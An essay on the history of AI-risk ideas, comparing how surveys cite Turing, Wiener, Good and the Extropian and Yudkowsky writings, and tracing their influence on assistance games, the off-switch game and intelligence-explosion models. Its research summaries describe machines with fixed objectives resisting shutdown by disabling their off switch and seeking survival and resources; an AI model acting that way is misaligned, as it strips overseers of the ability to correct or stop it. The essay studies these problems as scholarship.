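The table compares these texts with others that introduce AI risk to new readers. The first column of names covers people who wrote before Vinge's essay, including novelists, and the second covers Vinge and everyone after him. "Turing (1951)" means the list includes at least one of the two radio talks, and "Turing (1950)" means it includes only the paper on the imitation game.

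| Date | Text and part compared | Earlier figures named | Vinge, the mailing lists and later writers named |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Bostrom, *Superintelligence*: early history and notes | Wiener, Good, Fredkin, Minsky | Vinge, Kurzweil |
| 2019 | Russell, *Human Compatible*: discussion of the risk | Butler, Turing (1951), Wiener, Good | Bostrom |
| 2019 | Jaan Tallinn's essay in *Possible Minds* | Turing (1951), Wiener | Yudkowsky |
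| 2023 | Burden and colleagues: first two eras | Shelley, Butler, Asimov, Turing (1950), von Neumann, Good, Lukasiewicz | Vinge, Kurzweil, Yudkowsky, Bostrom, "online communities" |
| 2023 | *TASRA*: historical paragraphs | Butler, Čapek, Turing (1951), Wiener, Good | Hibbard, Yudkowsky, Barrat, Bostrom |
| Mid-2020s | Wikipedia on existential risk from AI: history section | Butler, Turing (1951), Good, Minsky | Joy, Bostrom |
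| 2025 | Druzin and colleagues: passage on the intelligence explosion | Good | Yudkowsky, Bostrom |
| 2026 | Chan and colleagues: whole paper | Turing (1951), Good | None of Vinge, Yudkowsky or Bostrom |
| Undated | pedrochaves: whole article | Butler, Čapek, Campbell, Asimov, Turing (1950), von Neumann, Good, Minsky | Vinge, the Extropians list, Yudkowsky, Goertzel |

Eight of these nine texts name Good, but several leave out Turing's prediction that machines would take control, and several leave out Wiener altogether. Citing all three is less standard than the short histories suggest. Russell wrote one of the lists that include all three, and he co-wrote *TASRA*, which also includes them, with Andrew Critch.

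The agreement about Good is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the compilers were reading one another, and a copied list adds little to the evidence of the original. Druzin and colleagues cite the chapter by Burden and colleagues, who call Good the first to propose the idea. pedrochaves based his article on Muehlhauser's series, and both omit Wiener. He also introduces an error of his own by swapping the dates of Vinge's essay (1993) and *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992).

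The open letters contain much less history. The January 2015 letter on research priorities for AI, the one-sentence statement on extinction of May 2023 and the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence name no ancestors. The March 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause cites Bostrom's and Russell's books in its notes, but no author from before 2014. A letter gets its authority from the people who sign it, so an organiser who has Hinton's signature gains little by quoting Turing. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares likewise began *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with the May 2023 statement and the eminent scientists who had signed it.

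Speakers have used Turing more freely. Russell told a United States Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that Turing had warned people in 1951 to expect machines to take control, and that they had ignored him. That November the British government held its first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where Turing and Good had worked together.

### What the quotations leave out

Burden and colleagues quote Good's famous paragraph at length, including the word "docile", but leave out the opening sentence of his paper, which is about the survival of man. Critch and Russell write in *TASRA* that Good drew attention to "the additional threat" of self-improvement leading to a loss of control. Good did see that threat, but their summary omits that he was urging people to build the machine quickly.

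*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* makes the opposite omission, ending its quotation from Good where machines have left human intelligence far behind, just before the condition that the machine be docile. Ord also describes Good's idea as AI systems "increasing their own intelligence", which fits a seed AI better than what Good described. Ord correctly points out that Good left one step unstated. The explosion depends on the first machine designing a second, the second a third, and so on.

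Druzin and colleagues keep Good's condition about docility but start quoting partway through his argument. They omit his definition of the machine and his observation that designing machines is an intellectual activity, and they put the word "If" before his conclusion. This turns Good's deduction into an assumption and leaves out his reason for it.

Quotations of Turing usually omit his reference to Samuel Butler's *Erewhon*. Muehlhauser's timeline omits it too, and another ellipsis there cuts Turing's remarks that the machines would not die and could converse with each other. Wikipedia's longer quotation has included the reference to Butler in recent years, and Russell discusses *Erewhon* in *Human Compatible*.

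Leaving out *Erewhon* can also lead readers to count Butler, Turing and Wiener as independent ancestors. Critch and Russell write that fiction writers recognised the risk first and computer scientists warned of it later, and they list the three as separate people who saw it. But Turing named Butler as the source of his picture of the risk, and Wiener discussed Butler's prediction in the 1960 article. A list of names and dates doesn't show Butler's influence on Turing and Wiener, which is better documented than any influence those two had on Yudkowsky.

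Wiener's argument loses the most in later quotation. In 2016, Russell and his colleagues placed a common shortened version of his sentence at the head of a technical paper. This version goes from a machine "with whose operation we cannot interfere effectively" straight to the need for the right purpose. It omits his reason why people cannot interfere, which is that the machine acts too fast and too irrevocably for them to get the information in time. It therefore leaves out both his concern with speed and his argument that an off switch is useless to an operator who cannot tell that anything is wrong. Critch and Russell restate the rest in modern terms, as the problem of ensuring that the purpose is "aligned with actual human preferences".

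Writers on AI risk also generally leave out Wiener's politics, including the nuclear war game in his 1960 article and the worries in his books about unemployment and about rulers who would use machines against their own people. They keep his remarks about the machine's purpose. *The history of digital ethics* omits those remarks but includes his worry about rulers. Chan and colleagues warn that an intelligence explosion could erode checks on power and tempt rival states to take pre-emptive action. They might have found Wiener's remarks on war and political control useful, since these are closer to both warnings than anything in the talk by Turing that they cite.

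Wikipedia's editors have made a more serious mistake about Good. They have said in their history section that he and Minsky occasionally worried that a superintelligence might seize control, but that neither called for action. But in his 1970 article, Good called for an association to work on safeguards. Bostrom had reported this in his endnote, and Wikipedia's editors cite his book.

### "A profound influence on later thinkers"

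Burden and colleagues claim that twentieth-century speculation had "a profound influence" on later thinkers, but they document one link, saying that Vinge draws heavily on Good's idea. That correctly describes Vinge's 1993 essay, but it does not show that he got the idea from Good, and his own recollections suggest that he reached the Singularity through his fiction. They describe the founding of the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky's definition of Friendly AI and his later proposal that a machine should carry out what people would want if they knew more, but they do not say what he had read. They also describe Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and his paperclip machine without naming a predecessor for either.

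The chapter's structure even counts against the claim. Burden and colleagues describe the 2000s as "a paradigm shift" from speculative futurism to reasoning with decision theory and Bayesian statistics. If that is right, the main novelty of Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's work did not come from the previous century's speculations. Good was a leading Bayesian statistician, so his statistical work might connect him to theirs, but Burden and colleagues do not suggest this. They also offer no evidence that would distinguish influence from resemblance, such as a letter, a reading list or a borrowed phrase.

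The "later thinkers" in their sentence are people who came after the mathematical and technical breakthroughs that made it possible to formalise the old ideas. Read charitably, that could mean researchers who entered the field after about 2012, when neural networks began to work well. Many of them would have met Good's paragraph in Bostrom's book, and the paragraph is known to have converted Muehlhauser. The statement may therefore be true of the field's second generation. But the chapter places it before the section on Yudkowsky and Bostrom, so most readers will take "later thinkers" to include them.

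Burden and colleagues end their account of the early ideas by saying that the old speculations "set the stage" for academic work and brought some ideas about AI risk to the public. This weaker claim is easier to defend, and Clarke's *2001* alone would support the second part.

### Fair credit, or a history with a gap?

These lists may be ordinary scholarly courtesy. Turing, Wiener and Good wrote about the danger decades before anyone founded an institute to study it, and Good supplied the name now in common use. An author with two sentences for history will naturally cite the earliest sources he knows. The compilers generally don't conceal later writers, either. *TASRA* cites Yudkowsky and Hibbard in the next paragraph, and Druzin and colleagues cite Yudkowsky several times.

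The other reading is that these lists of ancestors leave out a transhumanist subculture. On this view, the subject reached universities and companies largely through the Extropians and SL4 mailing lists and the Singularity Institute, but scholars now prefer to trace it to three famous mathematicians. Critch and Russell's account goes from Good in 1966 to "this century", skipping Vinge's essay and all of the 1990s. Their first citation of Yudkowsky is his 2008 chapter from Oxford University Press, although he had published a book on the subject online in 2001.

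Goertzel, who took part in the early discussions, made the best-informed case for this reading. In 2015 he reviewed *Superintelligence* in a section headed "Scratch the surface of Bostrom, find Yudkowsky". He thought Bostrom had taken arguments that Yudkowsky had scattered through mailing lists, blog posts and essays and restated them with an analytic philosopher's care. He added that Chalmers had done the same in 2010 for a case that Vinge and Kurzweil had already made informally. Goertzel admired Bostrom's ability to discuss themes that "would normally reek of SF" in a way that sober people could take seriously.

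Goertzel overstated Yudkowsky's importance, though he had no obvious reason to, since he disagreed with both Yudkowsky and Bostrom about the danger. In his abstract he says that nearly all of Bostrom's core ideas appeared "previously or concurrently" in Yudkowsky's thinking, but in the review itself he says that every big idea in Bostrom's book had come from Yudkowsky earlier. In 1998 Bostrom was already imagining a superintelligence that turned the universe into park benches, when Yudkowsky still expected superintelligent beings to be ethical. Goertzel himself called his summary oversimplified and not quite fair to Bostrom.

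His general point holds for at least one idea. Druzin and colleagues credit Bostrom with "instrumental convergence", the tendency of machines with very different goals to seek survival and resources, and mention a similar idea of Stephen Omohundro's. Burden and colleagues credit Omohundro first and then Bostrom. Yudkowsky had described the same tendency in *Creating Friendly AI*, as "convergent subgoals", several years before Omohundro's 2008 paper. Both groups credited the later, more formal statements and missed the earlier one on the web.

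A calculation in the paper by Chan and colleagues is another example, though a less clear one. They let A stand for the quality of AI software and E for the amount of research effort, and assume that

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ.

λ measures how much extra progress comes from extra effort, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the software improves. Once machines do all the research, research effort (E) grows in proportion to the quality of the software (A). The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so progress speeds up whenever λ is larger than β.

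From published estimates for three areas of AI research they take average values of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. Each doubling of A then takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take

4.5 × (1 + 0.76 + 0.76² + … + 0.76⁸) ≈ 17 months,

by which time progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. The estimates are rough, and for two of the three areas the plausible range includes values at which progress would slow down.

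In "Staring into the Singularity", Yudkowsky used the same kind of series, with each doubling taking half as long as the last. In the newer notation, this amounts to setting λ to 1 and β to 0, which means that ideas never get harder to find. Hanson in effect objected to those values in September 1998, when he argued that more engineers had not produced proportionally faster progress. Chan and colleagues stop after nine doublings and warn that the formula breaks down in the limit that Yudkowsky had presented as the Singularity, where it predicts infinite progress in a finite time.

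Good's paper has no such calculation. The Extropians archive is a better source than *Advances in Computers* for when people began to argue about whether the doublings would shorten, and by how much. Chan and colleagues' one sentence of history omits the people who were discussing their question in 1998. This is not a failure to acknowledge a source, since they took their formula from economists who study innovation, and nothing suggests that they had the mailing-list argument in mind.

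Writers who do remember the subculture can also get it wrong. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) traces Friendly AI largely to MIRI and cites *Creating Friendly AI*, but gives "hardwiring artificial agents with our core values" as an example of the method. Yudkowsky spent much of that book arguing that a self-modifying machine might delete a rule its programmers had built in. The paper cites the right book but presents nearly the opposite of its argument, which suggests that people can come to cite "Yudkowsky 2001" without reading it, as they have "Good 1965".

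Some critics explain the field's origins entirely through the subculture. In a 2024 article on what they call the "TESCREAL bundle", the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres traced the pursuit of general AI, and much of the worry about it, through transhumanism, Extropianism and Singularitarianism back to the eugenics movement. The Extropians were important in the 1990s, which supports the middle part of this history. Gebru and Torres wanted this ancestry to count against the field, as other writers want Turing's name to count in its favour, but neither ancestry shows whether a superintelligent machine would be dangerous.

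A few accounts name both origins. pedrochaves goes from Butler and Good to Vinge and the Extropians list, and says that these early discussions gave rise to Yudkowsky and Goertzel. Burden and colleagues briefly mention the online communities of the 2000s. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has given money to many AI safety organisations, is more specific in his essay in *Possible Minds*. He makes clear that Yudkowsky persuaded him, and begins with a four-hour conversation they had in 2009, when he had already been following Yudkowsky's blog. Later in the essay, he quotes Turing and Wiener and concludes that the field's pioneers were the first to give the warning.

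## Did the rediscovered texts change later research?

A text can begin to influence research long after it was written, as Mendel's paper did. Turing, Wiener and Good may likewise have had little effect on Yudkowsky in 2001 but a large effect on people who read them after 2010. A late citation does not establish this, because authors often quote someone famous in an introduction and then make the same argument they would have made anyway.

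A reader can test whether a citation is decorative by deleting it, along with everything the author took from it, and rereading the argument. If each later step still has the premises it needs, the citation was decorative. The author was relying on the older text if a definition, premise or method is now missing. Sometimes the calculations still work but the reader can no longer tell what problem they solve, in which case the question came from the older text.

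By this test, the argument in the 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues does not depend on Good, although they cite him in their introduction and conclusion. Their case for taking an intelligence explosion seriously depends on estimates of how much progress extra research effort brings, and these estimates would be the same if they had not known of his work.

The test applies only to the finished text. A scientist may get an idea from an old article and then write a proof that doesn't depend on the article, so dates and recollections matter too.

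### Russell's case against fixed objectives

Stuart Russell has done more technical work around a quotation from Wiener than anyone else. He mainly objects to what he calls the "standard model" of AI, in which designers write down a fixed, known objective and build a machine to optimise it (Russell 2022, *If We Succeed*). In an essay for OpenMind, he makes the same complaint about economics, statistics, control theory and operations research. Researchers in these fields study how to achieve objectives but say little about how to identify the ones that people really want.

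Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, explained why this is dangerous. If a system controls n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, it will often set the others to extreme values, and people may care about one of those. For example, suppose a town has 100 units of water to divide between a factory and the town's residents, and it tells a machine to maximise the factory's output. The machine gives the factory all 100 units because the objective does not include the residents, whereas a less capable machine might have left them some.

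Wiener's bottle factory fits this description, since its owner asked for production and forgot about sales. Russell's more general version explains why leaving something out of the objective tends to produce an extreme result instead of a slightly disappointing one.

### Machines that learn what people want

Russell and three colleagues proposed an alternative in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016). They described a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward. The reward depends on the human's preferences, but only the human knows them. The robot starts with a range of possible preferences and narrows them down by watching what the human does. Researchers now call such games assistance games.

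The method grew out of inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program observes someone's behaviour and infers what reward that person is pursuing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two flaws in having a robot adopt the reward it infers. First, a robot that watches someone in the morning may learn that people want coffee and then seek coffee for itself. They fixed this by giving the robot the permanent aim of doing well by the human's standards. Second, the program assumes the person is doing the task as efficiently as possible, when she might do better to teach the robot.

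In their example, the human first makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple. The robot then makes 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to her and a staple 0.51, and the robot initially considers every division of value between the two equally likely. If she maximises the value of her own two items, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot concludes that she prefers staples, perhaps strongly, and makes 90, which are worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, her items are worth only 1.00, but a robot that takes this as a sign of nearly even preferences will make 50 of each, worth 50. She therefore loses 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

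Russell told Edge, an online magazine, that machines would have plenty to learn from, because most of what people have written or filmed is about human actions. He also admitted that humans are inconsistent, irrational and weak-willed, which makes their preferences hard to infer.

Wiener advised people to be quite sure of a machine's purpose before they start it. In an assistance game, they don't have to write the purpose down in full, because the robot keeps learning it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues open their paper with Wiener's sentence, which describes the problem, but they took their method from elsewhere. Their definitions, proofs and paperclip example don't depend on the quotation.

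### Turing's power switch

Five months later the same four authors used Turing in a similar way in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). They quoted his passing mention, in a 1951 radio talk, of "turning off the power at strategic moments" and asked how hard that would be. As Yudkowsky had argued in 2001, a robot with a fixed objective has a reason to disable its switch.

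In their game, the robot can carry out a plan at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait while the human decides whether to stop it. Suppose the robot thinks that the plan has a 70 per cent chance of being worth 10 to her and a 30 per cent chance of costing her 20. Acting at once is worth, on average,

0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1.

Switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits, and she stops the plan only when it is bad, the average is

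0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7.

The robot does best by leaving the switch alone, because her decision tells it something about what she wants.

The robot loses this reason to wait if it is certain what the plan is worth. If it knows that the plan is worth 10 and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that she will stop it by mistake, waiting is worth only 9. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let its passenger switch it off. The robot has a reason to wait only if it is unsure what people want and people are reasonably good at judging its plans.

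Wiener had doubted that people could meet the second condition in time. A robot that waits for an answer gives people the time they need, but they still have to understand the plan. His article would have been a useful objection here.

The proofs in "The Off-Switch Game" don't depend on Turing, and he was not the only source of its question. "The Off-Switch Game" compares its game to the "shutdown problem" that Nate Soares, Eliezer Yudkowsky and others had set out in 2015, the problem of designing a machine that lets people switch it off but otherwise behaves normally. The technical problem therefore reached Russell's group more directly from Yudkowsky, a Friendly AI writer, than from Turing.

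Researchers are still extending these games. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models the human as sending the robot messages about her preferences, and considers people who cannot rank every pair of options. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), the human takes the robot's current beliefs into account when choosing her next move. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) accepts that a machine should stay uncertain and open to correction, but adds rules for deciding when it should act at all. Any influence Wiener has had on this work probably came mainly through Russell.

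### Did Wiener prompt the work or illustrate it?

The order of publication suggests that Russell used Wiener's sentence to illustrate an idea he already had. Russell wrote about inverse reinforcement learning in 1998 and, with Andrew Ng, in 2000. The 2010 edition of his textbook with Peter Norvig described a vacuum-cleaning robot that is rewarded for cleaning up dirt and earns the most reward by dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again. The same edition named Yudkowsky and Stephen Omohundro, so by then Russell knew of recent writing about machines with the wrong goals. In 2014 he used fairy tales and Midas to explain the problem. The technical paper that opens with Wiener's sentence appeared in 2016.

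Russell's statements also support this. In the OpenMind essay, he says that people may give machines objectives that do not match their own, before adding that Wiener "put it this way". In slides published by the Future of Life Institute (2017), he lists Turing, Wiener and King Midas one after another as answers to the question of what is bad about better AI, so Wiener serves the same purpose there as a mythical king.

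According to *AI and uncertainty*, he has also said that the idea came to him during a sabbatical in Paris, when he was on his way to a choir rehearsal and listening to Samuel Barber's *Agnus Dei*. It "just sprang into my mind", he recalled, that what mattered was the overall quality of human experience, and that AI should serve it. People remember moments of insight more easily than months of reading, so Wiener's absence from this account is only weak evidence that he didn't influence the idea.

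There is some evidence that Wiener's article influenced Russell's research. Slides Russell prepared for MIRI end with two sentences from the close of the article, about the need to imagine where new powers may lead. Few people quote these sentences, so he had very probably read the article itself. He would then have seen Wiener's remark about two agencies with a common purpose that one has not fully explained to the other. This closely matches an assistance game, which has two players, a shared reward and incomplete information about that reward.

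However, Russell and his colleagues had other sources for this arrangement. They discuss earlier models of a helper that does not know its user's goal, and the economics of employers who cannot specify exactly what they want from employees. Wiener may have encouraged Russell to apply his old method to safety, but the method would very probably have existed without Wiener.

### Good's claim as a question about returns

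Yudkowsky (2013) begins *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* with the famous paragraph in which Good predicted that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky disputes the word "unquestionably", remarking that many people have since questioned the prediction. He recasts it as a question about returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much further improvement each gain makes possible when a machine uses its intelligence to improve its intelligence.

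He calls this number k, as he did in his 2006 chapter. The table shows the total after ten rounds if the first gain is 10 points and each later gain is k times the one before.

| k | First four gains | Total after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 | About 20 |
| 1 | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 10, 15, 22.5, 33.75 | About 1,133 |

Good's argument establishes that the first gain can lead to a second, but it says nothing about the size of k.

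Yudkowsky describes three possibilities. In an "intelligence fizzle", k is well below 1 because machines soon run out of easy discoveries and then need vastly more effort for each small gain. In an "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1, and AI gradually speeds up the economy. In an "intelligence explosion", k is much greater than 1, and a machine improves too fast for people to respond.

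He then discusses evidence that might show which is right. Chess programs support pessimism about returns, since exponentially more computing power has brought only steady gains in playing strength. Human evolution may support optimism, because going from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the previous step. Yudkowsky calls his summary of this argument "incredibly oversimplified".

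He also returned to Fermi's reactor. Its k was 1.0006, and its output doubled only every two minutes because some of its neutrons came out after a delay. With the same k and no delays, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. How fast a process runs away therefore depends on how long each round takes as well as on how much it returns.

Yudkowsky ended his quotation from Good just before the condition that the machine be docile, the only part of the sentence that concerns control. He wanted to separate the question of how fast a machine could improve from that of what goals it would have, and he summarised the second elsewhere in the report. Even so, the omission is odd for the founder of Friendly AI.

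The arithmetic does not depend on Good. Yudkowsky had been using the reactor example since 2006, and had argued about returns with Robin Hanson since 1998. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects a long exchange from late 2008. In it, Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, that keeps improving its own tools until it can take over the world. He compared it with a real team led by Douglas Engelbart, who had planned in 1962 to use computers to build better computer tools. The team showed the public the first mouse in 1968, but lost most of its funding a few years later and never gained comparable power. The book also includes Yudkowsky's 2013 report, which continues this argument.

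Yet Yudkowsky does rely on Good in the report. He takes the problem from Good, though not the means of solving it, and uses Good's definition to decide what counts as an answer. Economists had modelled economies that grow faster because computers replace workers, but those models contained no machine that was smarter than any human and could invent smarter ones. Yudkowsky needed Good's definition, or an equivalent, to say what they had left out.

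Other researchers have adopted Yudkowsky's newer definition of an intelligence explosion. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) introduces the subject with Good and then gives Yudkowsky's definition, which is based on returns on cognitive investment.

### Good in research on automated AI development

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, discusses an intelligence explosion "of the kind defined by Good (1959)", citing the obscure IBM report that Muehlhauser had included in his timeline. But its analysis depends on r, a ratio that economists use to measure returns to research. In the formula that Chan and colleagues use, r is λ divided by β, so progress accelerates when r is above 1. Whether r is above 1 is the same kind of question as Yudkowsky's, but researchers can try to answer it with historical data.

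Chan and colleagues report central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9, all very uncertain. They share Good's main idea, that machines will help build better machines, but change his argument in two ways.

Their machine only has to match experts at AI research and run in enough copies, whereas Good's surpasses everyone at everything. They calculate that one leading company's computers could support the equivalent of at least several million top researchers, compared with the thousands of people it employs. An intelligence explosion could therefore begin with a larger and faster workforce, before any machine was ultraintelligent in Good's sense.

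Good also treated designing machines as a purely intellectual activity, so a cleverer machine would be better at it. Chan and colleagues point out that AI research also needs computing power, data and time. A training run can take three months or more, however clever its designer. Some tasks may also be hard to automate and hold up the rest. The evidence on these obstacles is mixed, and Chan and colleagues conclude that an intelligence explosion is possible, but they do not accept Good's claim that it would "unquestionably" follow.

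Toby Ord engages with Good more closely in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. He argues that many recent models measure how efficiently AI systems do a given amount of work, so they predict an "efficiency explosion" rather than the growth in intelligence that Good had in mind. Like Yudkowsky's report, the paper uses Good's definition to show what is missing.

Ord then examines how long each round of improvement takes. If every round doubles a machine's ability and takes a year, the machine is 1,024 times as able after ten years, and its ability remains finite on any later date. The model predicts infinite ability only if the rounds keep getting shorter fast enough, as they do in Yudkowsky's "Staring into the Singularity". Ord thinks it highly unlikely that the time for each round could shrink towards zero. He expects growth to accelerate for a period, then become fast but steady,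 and then level off. This is a serious objection to Yudkowsky's calculation, but it doesn't affect Good's own paragraph, because Good had predicted only that machines would leave people far behind.

*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) rejects Good's argument altogether because nobody has observed an intelligence explosion in sixty years of trying. It also attributes to Good the phrase "far beyond the human level in all respects", which is not in his famous passage. The lack of an explosion counts against Good's forecasts, since he expected an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. It counts much less against his reasoning, which concerns what would happen once such a machine existed.

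Evidence about the early stages is becoming available. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI systems' share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. But they say the resulting productivity gains are not yet large enough to start an explosion.
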